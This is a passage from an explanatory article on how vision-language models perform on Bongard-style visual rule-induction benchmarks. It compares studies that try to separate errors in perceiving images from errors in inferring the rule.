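| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both | 86.5% | 51 |

The second test covers problems #2 to #100, of which people solved 47 on average. Each model solved seven more problems with the full method. Part of this gain may come from proposing twelve rules instead of one, but Langenfeld and colleagues didn't measure how much.

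The grading is also somewhat uncertain, because the two raters disagreed on ten problems in the full results for Claude, which include BP #1. Langenfeld and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if both raters accepted the answer, so the count of 51 is fairly strict.

When given the rule, Claude scored higher on spatial rules by writing programs (79.2%) than by reasoning in words (74.4%). On number rules, verbal reasoning scored higher, at 87.8% against 75.6% for programs. Many number rules require dividing a figure into parts, which is hard to program.

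Combining the two methods gave the best result on spatial rules, 81.5%, but scored 83.3% on number rules, less than the verbal method alone. One likely reason is that the combined method uses a program whenever one classifies at least nine of the ten labelled images correctly. A flawed program can do this by chance, especially after fitting, and replace a better verbal answer.

With the full method, Claude solved BP #36 and BP #37 but not BP #27, which requires comparing the numbers of solid and outlined figures. On BP #71, its rule included a circle with something inside it but not the further level of nesting.

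Like the program search on photographs, this method can only choose among the candidates it has. Langenfeld and colleagues say it failed on BP #75, in which a triangle is on the concave side of an arc, because the model never proposed the right rule. The model had done well on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes, so the difficulty seems to be combining the two ideas.

Measuring pixels is also much easier in Bongard's drawings than in photographs. A program can find the outline of a black figure on a white background with a few lines of code, but finding the outline of a doughnut on a crowded table requires another vision model.

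### Scores of newer models

None of these results shows what the best current models can do. As of early December 2026, the strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, don't appear to have published scores on Bongard-HOI, Bongard-OpenWorld or Bongard-RWR. The table lists the most relevant results from other tests, including some on related benchmarks.

| Published | Model | Benchmark | Task | Score |
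|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Bongard-OpenWorld | Label one image | 93.6% |
| July 2025 | Phi-3.5-Vision, fine-tuned | Bongard-HOI | Label one image | 78.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-4.1 | Bongard-OpenWorld, 44 problems | Label one image | 72.7% |
| 2026 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | BMRS (satellite and aerial images) | State the rule | 89.3% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6-Sol | Bongard-Forge100k (computer-drawn shapes), familiar rules | Choose the rule | 68.8% |

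*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* reports the result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is 25 points above the best direct score on Bongard-OpenWorld in the study by Wüst and colleagues, even though both papers tested models from 2025. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is larger, and it could see the support images while labelling the query instead of relying on a written rule.

The queries in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, which uses its own division of the dataset, were probably also easier than the original ones. A classifier that compared averages scored 76% on them with the image features of Pixtral 12B and 87% with those of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The same kind of classifier scored only 10–15% on the original queries, which Wu and colleagues chose to be atypical.

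Prompt layout can also change a score greatly. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Vision labelled 59.0% of the Bongard-OpenWorld queries correctly with one layout and 79.4% with another that grouped the images by side at the end of the prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored 92.2% with the first layout. On Bongard-HOI, fine-tuning raised its score from 52.1% to 78.6%.

The GPT-4.1 score is recent, but the model dates from April 2025. Huang and colleagues presented the twelve support images as earlier turns in a conversation, with the correct label as the reply to each. This layout probably didn't affect the score much, because on a different task, classifying paintings, GPT-4.1 did about equally well with all the examples in a single message.

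GPT-6-Sol, released in September 2026, is the newest model with a score on any Bongard-style benchmark in the table. It scored 84.1% on new combinations of rules without being trained for the task. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that Xu and colleagues trained for the task scored only 58.7% on those combinations, though it beat GPT-6-Sol on familiar rules with 87.3%.

Other tests of rule induction suggest that the strongest models would do much better than the five in the study by Wüst and colleagues. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, scored 42.4%, so small open models can be a poor guide to how well the strongest ones perform.

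A solver that succeeds on grids may still fail on photographs, where it also has to decide which of many visible details matter. Testing this directly would take fairly few prompts. The three test sets used by Wüst and colleagues contain 426 problems, so direct prompting would need 426 prompts to obtain the rules and, with two queries per problem, 852 to apply them.

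## Whether errors come from seeing or from inferring the rule

A model that fails a Bongard problem may have misread the photographs, or it may have read them correctly but inferred the wrong rule. If the rule is "carry surfboard", a model that mistakes someone standing beside a board for someone carrying it has made a perception error. It has made an inference error if it reads all twelve images correctly but settles on "a surfboard", which is wrong because some of the negatives also contain surfboards. Both errors can lead to the same wrong label, so a score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

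Researchers can separate errors in seeing from errors in inferring the rule by doing one of the two steps for the model. They can give it a correct written description of every image. If its score rises a lot, misreading the images was a large part of the problem. If the score barely changes, the model couldn't find the rule even from correct descriptions. Researchers can also use program search to find the rule, so that the model only has to read the images.

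### The Gavagai benchmark

Ogata and colleagues designed the Gavagai benchmark, published in November 2026, for this kind of test. The name comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of someone who hears the unknown word "gavagai" near a rabbit and can't tell whether it means the rabbit, a part of it, or something else about the scene. Each problem has only one positive image and one to five negatives, so a solver has to rely almost entirely on the negatives to eliminate incorrect rules.

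Each image shows an AI-generated animal with one of eight shapes, one of five skin textures and one of five patterns. One example is a horse with snake scales and cow patches. The rule is always a single attribute, so for this image it could be "horse", "snake scales" or "cow patches". If the negatives are a squirrel with snake scales and a camel with cow patches, the rule must be "horse".

Of the eight queries, two share only the shape with the positive image, two only the texture, two only the pattern, and two share nothing. A model that picks the wrong attribute therefore rejects both positive queries and wrongly accepts two of the six negatives, which gives a balanced accuracy of 33%. A model that picks one of the three attributes at random would score about 56% on average. Many of the smaller open models scored lower.

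### Replacing one stage at a time

In the main test, the model sees the images, and the prompt names the three categories and explains that exactly one attribute matters. Three further conditions use the same problems but replace the images with text:

- **Own readings.** The model first names the shape, texture and pattern of each image separately, choosing from lists. It then solves the problem from these answers.
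- **True attributes.** The prompt gives the correct shape, texture and pattern of every image.
- **Rule given.** The prompt gives the rule and the query's true attributes, so the model only has to apply the rule.

Ogata and colleagues calculate two gaps from the scores:

$$\text{perception gap} = \text{BA}_{\text{true attributes}} - \text{BA}_{\text{own readings}}$$

$$\text{reasoning gap} = \text{BA}_{\text{rule given}} - \text{BA}_{\text{true attributes}}$$

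The table shows the largest model tested from each of three open families.

| | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma 4 31B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 65.9% | 67.1% | 61.7% |
| Own readings | 71.4% | 71.9% | 68.1% |
| True attributes | 77.7% | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| Rule given | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perception gap | 6.3 points | 12.9 points | 27.8 points |
| Reasoning gap | 22.3 points | 15.1 points | 4.1 points |

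Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B had similar scores on the images, but InternVL3.5 struggled mainly with seeing them and Qwen3-VL with inferring the rule. Given correct descriptions, InternVL3.5 almost solved the benchmark, while Qwen3-VL still made many mistakes. On single images, both models recognized almost every shape, but InternVL3.5 named the texture correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 91% for Qwen3-VL.

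Inferring the rule was a serious obstacle for most of the 16 open models. Ten of them scored only 46–69% when given the true attributes, although nearly all could apply a stated rule almost perfectly.

### Problems with the two gaps

The calculation favours the reasoning gap. Suppose a model reads all the images in a problem correctly with probability $s$, infers the right rule from correct readings with probability $r$, and otherwise guesses. Its expected score is

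$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{sr}{2}$$

If $s$ and $r$ are both 0.5, the model scores 62.5%. Giving it the true attributes raises the score to 75%, and giving it the rule raises the score to 100%. The perception gap is then 12.5 percentage points and the reasoning gap is 25, even though the model is equally bad at both stages.

Ogata and colleagues recognized this asymmetry and added a fairer check. They took each model's own readings and either corrected them or passed them to a program that does the elimination perfectly. Qwen3-VL 32B gained more from the program (82.8%, against 77.7% with corrected readings), while InternVL3.5 38B gained far more from corrected readings (95.9%, against 71.8% with the program). The check changed the diagnosis for three of the 16 models, including Gemma 4 31B, which turned out to be limited more by perception.

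Another result suggests that both gaps leave something out. For 679 queries, InternVL3.5 38B read every attribute of every relevant image correctly when it saw the images one at a time. When it saw the images together, it scored 61.7% on these queries, the same as its overall score, so misreading is probably not its main problem. It would probably have scored close to 96% if it had been given the same correct attributes as text.

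This model can read the images and can infer a rule from text, but it often fails when it has to do both at once. Ogata and colleagues conclude that the model does only slightly worse when working from images than from its own readings of them, since the average difference was about six points. But that average includes many problems where the readings were wrong, which hides how much worse the model does with images when the readings are right. Ogata and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not rely on the same readings when it classifies images directly.

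### Negatives that each remove one candidate

Some negatives in the benchmark differ from the positive image in only one attribute, so one such negative is enough to identify the rule. Others, such as the squirrel and the camel, each eliminate one candidate rule, and the model has to combine them.

| Model | Images, one negative is enough | Images, must combine | True attributes, one negative is enough | True attributes, must combine |
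|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 68.3% | 62.8% | 87.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1% | 62.1% | 95.4% | 71.7% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 62.9% | 60.1% | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 89.6% | 87.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90.6% | 90.2% | not tested | not tested |

The drop with true attributes is the study's clearest evidence of inference errors, because the model has nothing to misread and a simple program solves every problem. The drop is also relevant to photographs, because the rule "carry surfboard" also needed more than one kind of negative example.

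Dividing the work into separate prompts helped the large open models. The model describes the images, proposes up to five rules, and checks each rule against each image with a yes-or-no question. Qwen3-VL 32B improved from 55.1% to 69.3% this way without a hint about the categories. Telling it to think step by step in one answer raised its score only to 59.5%. Because the model looks at one image at a time, the procedure makes both seeing and inferring easier, so the gain doesn't show which one caused the errors.

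### What the commercial models needed to know

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 88.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 90.4% when the prompt named the three categories. Without that information, they scored 71.4% and 74.8%. Ogata and colleagues interpret the difference as a weakness in working out which rules to consider.

That may be right, but the shorter prompt also omits the fact that only one attribute matters, and without it the examples don't determine the answer. "A horse with snake scales" fits the examples in the horse problem as well as "horse" does, and under that rule all eight queries are negative. A model that reasoned this way would score 50% without making a logical mistake.

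Ogata and colleagues tested the category names and the single-attribute hint separately on six open models. Gemma 4 31B benefited only from the category names, while Qwen3-VL 32B benefited from both. They didn't run this test or the text-description tests on the commercial models, so the cause of the remaining errors is unknown. Both models did worst on rules about pattern, scoring 81–82%, compared with 94–96% on rules about shape. The two kinds of rule have the same logic, so the models may have misread some patterns, or they may prefer rules about shape.

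The benchmark also includes photographs of 297 newly described species, where the rule is that the animal belongs to a given species. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 97.5% when the negatives shared only the animal's phylum, a very broad group, and 75.7% when they shared its genus. The step-by-step procedure barely helped Qwen3-VL 32B at the genus level, which suggests that the model couldn't see the small differences that mattered. There is no human score for comparison, so some of these cases may be nearly impossible to solve from the photographs.

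### Drawing programs instead of drawings

In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) removed the need for vision from Bongard-LOGO by giving language models the programs that draw the images instead of the images themselves. Each program lists strokes such as `line_normal_1.000-0.500`, which means a plain line of length 1 with no turn after it.

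| Input | Models | Free-form shapes | Basic shapes | Human-designed shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Programs | Average of 12 language models | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Programs and the rule | Average of 12 language models | 79.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% |

The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, reached 96.2% on free-form problems. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that models fail on the images mainly because their visual representations lack the necessary structure, not because they can't reason.

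The image score and the program scores come from different models, which makes them hard to compare. The study also has a baseline in which four vision-language models averaged 62.6% on free-form problems, but Vaishnav and Tammet call this baseline visual in one place and symbolic in another, so it can't show how much a single model gains from switching from images to programs.

The programs also seem to make the inference much easier, at least for free-form problems, because they contain the sequence of strokes that defines the rule. A model can compare the query's program with the others almost as it would compare strings of text, without working out what the shape looks like.

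The control experiments support this suspicion. When Vaishnav and Tammet randomly reassigned the twelve examples to the positive and negative sides, Phi-4-Reasoning still gave the original label for 86.8% of free-form queries. No consistent rule separated the two sides anymore, so the model must have used something else. It could have compared the query with the half of the programs that were very similar to each other.

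In another control, shuffling the order of the strokes in the query reduced Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy to 52.6%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models use the structure of the program. The drop shows that order matters, but shuffling the strokes of a positive query also produces a different shape, so "negative" would often be the right answer even though the official label stays positive.

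The models were also much better on positive queries (98.5% on free-form problems) than on negative ones (61.4%). They probably accepted many of the near misses as examples of the rule.

Stating the rule added only about one point on average, whereas on the Gavagai benchmark it raised nearly every model to almost 100%. On the human-designed shapes, the models still scored 61% when given both the rule and a perfect record of every stroke. The remaining difficulty is probably working out the overall shape from a list of strokes. Someone looking at the drawing can see the shape easily, so the stroke programs may have made these problems harder.

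### Solving a problem and labelling its images

In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst and colleagues asked models to solve Bongard's original problems. In a separate test, they told the models the two rules for each problem and asked which one applied to each individual image. A model that understands a rule should be able to do both.

| Model | Problems solved | Problems with all 12 images labelled correctly | Both | Solved only | Labelled only |
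|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44 | 24 | 16 | 28 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 30 | 11 | 13 | 19 |

These models labelled every image correctly in only about a third to a half of the problems they had solved, though the overlap is somewhat larger in another count in the paper. Wüst and colleagues suggest that a model may infer a likely rule from its overall impression of the images without applying the rule to each one.

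But labeling all twelve images correctly is a strict standard. A model that labels 95% of images correctly, with independent errors, would get all twelve right only 54% of the time. Some rules, such as the size rule of BP #2, are also harder to judge from a single image without the others for comparison. The "solved only" column therefore exaggerates how often models found a rule without being able to see it in the images.

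BP #8 contrasts figures on the right of the picture with figures on the left. The models could identify the figures' positions but didn't infer that position was the rule. Seven of the eight models labelled all the images correctly, and the eighth got 94% right. Yet no model solved the problem in three attempts or included the rule in a list of 20 possible ones. Eighteen of the 20 human participants solved it.

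BP #36 and BP #37 both involve a triangle and a circle, and differ mainly in the extra square in #37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labelled all the images in #36 and 92% of those in #37, but it solved #36 in every attempt and #37 in none. People also found #37 harder. Of 20 people, 16 solved #36 and only four solved #37. Poor vision can't explain the difference, because the extra square hardly makes the triangle and circle harder to see.

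BP #16, which contrasts clockwise and counterclockwise spirals, is the opposite case. GPT-4o answered "clockwise" for all twelve images in every attempt, and no model did much better than guessing. A model that can't tell the two kinds of spiral apart has little chance of inferring the rule.

Models often generated the correct rule without giving it as their answer. When Wüst and colleagues asked o1 for 20 possible rules per problem, its lists included the correct rule for 72 problems, compared with the 44 it had solved. Some of this increase may come from GPT-4o, the grader, accepting incorrect rules. If it accepted 2% of them, a list of 20 incorrect rules would have a 33% chance of containing at least one that it marked correct.

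The human participants solved problems but didn't label single images, so they can be compared with the models only on solving. People solved 46% of the spatial problems on average, and o1 solved 17%. o1 did better than people on a group that included concepts such as "convex", solving 77% against their 54%. The spatial problems include both BP #8 and BP #16, so o1's low score on them has more than one cause.

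### What a simple classifier finds in the image features

*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* tests whether a model's image features contain enough information to label the query. It applies the closest-average classifier described earlier to the output of the model's image encoder, before the language part has processed it. If the classifier beats the model's own answers, the model isn't making good use of what its encoder provides.

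The next table compares the two for three small and medium-sized models, and adds their scores after fine-tuning on problems from the same benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Model's answers | Classifier on its features | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Bongard-HOI | 52.1% | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | Bongard-HOI | 57.8% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Bongard-HOI | 56.5% | 74.1% | 84.2% |
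| Phi-3.5-Vision | Bongard-OpenWorld | 59.0% | 84.0% | 92.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | Bongard-OpenWorld | 72.4% | 76.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Bongard-OpenWorld | 76.0% | 89.8% | 92.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the classifier scored higher than the model's own answers in all six cases. For the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, the model's answers on Bongard-OpenWorld scored about seven points higher than its classifier.

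Fine-tuning hardly changed the image features. Phi's classifier went from 84.0% to 84.4% on Bongard-OpenWorld, while its answers improved by 33 points. Training only the language part worked as well as also training the image encoder. Even postfix tuning, which adds a few trainable vectors after the images and leaves the model unchanged, raised Phi to 94.2%. These vectors can't alter how the model represents the images that come before them, so those representations must already have contained the necessary information.

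On Bongard-HOI, Phi reached only 63.2% with postfix tuning, and reaching 78.6% required changing the model's own weights. The paper concludes that the language part of the model is the bottleneck on both benchmarks, but leaves open whether further progress on Bongard-HOI needs better image features or better reasoning.

The evidence is strong that the models fail to use available information, but weaker that they fail at inferring rules. Much of Phi's difficulty on Bongard-OpenWorld was in keeping track of thirteen images, since grouping them by side in the prompt closed most of its gap. And the classifier may succeed without detecting what matters, for example by matching backgrounds.

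### Why the studies disagree

Vaishnav and Tammet worked on both the Bongard-LOGO study and *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, but the first study attributes errors to representation and the second to reasoning. The kind of rule probably explains much of the difference. Image encoders learn largely from photographs with captions, which often mention a surfboard or a wedding dress but rarely the order of strokes in a line drawing. Their features can therefore be good enough for Bongard-OpenWorld but poor for Bongard-LOGO.

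The Bongard-RWR+ results suggest that the rule matters more than whether the image is a photograph, since a simple classifier did little better than guessing on its photograph-like images of abstract rules. The models' weakness on contour and angle is consistent with this. But a low classifier score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the method uses every feature, and hundreds of others can easily obscure one relevant feature.

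Ogata and colleagues found opposite weaknesses in Qwen3-VL 32B and InternVL3.5 38B, even though both were tested on the same animals and rules. A claim that vision-language models can't see, or can't reason, is therefore unlikely to hold for all of them.

Part of the disagreement is about words. When the encoder captures a detail but the language model doesn't use it, one researcher can call this poor representation and another poor reasoning. InternVL3.5's errors on images it had read correctly are of this kind, as are many of Phi's errors before fine-tuning, and neither "seeing" nor "inferring" describes them well.

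No one has run the full set of Gavagai conditions on Bongard-HOI, Bongard-OpenWorld or Bongard-RWR. The main obstacle is that a photograph has no complete list of true attributes. Using the official labels would reveal the rule, for example by describing every positive image as "carry surfboard". A fair test would need people to describe each image in detail without knowing the rule or seeing the other images. For Bongard-RWR's 60 problems, with two queries each, that would take 840 descriptions.
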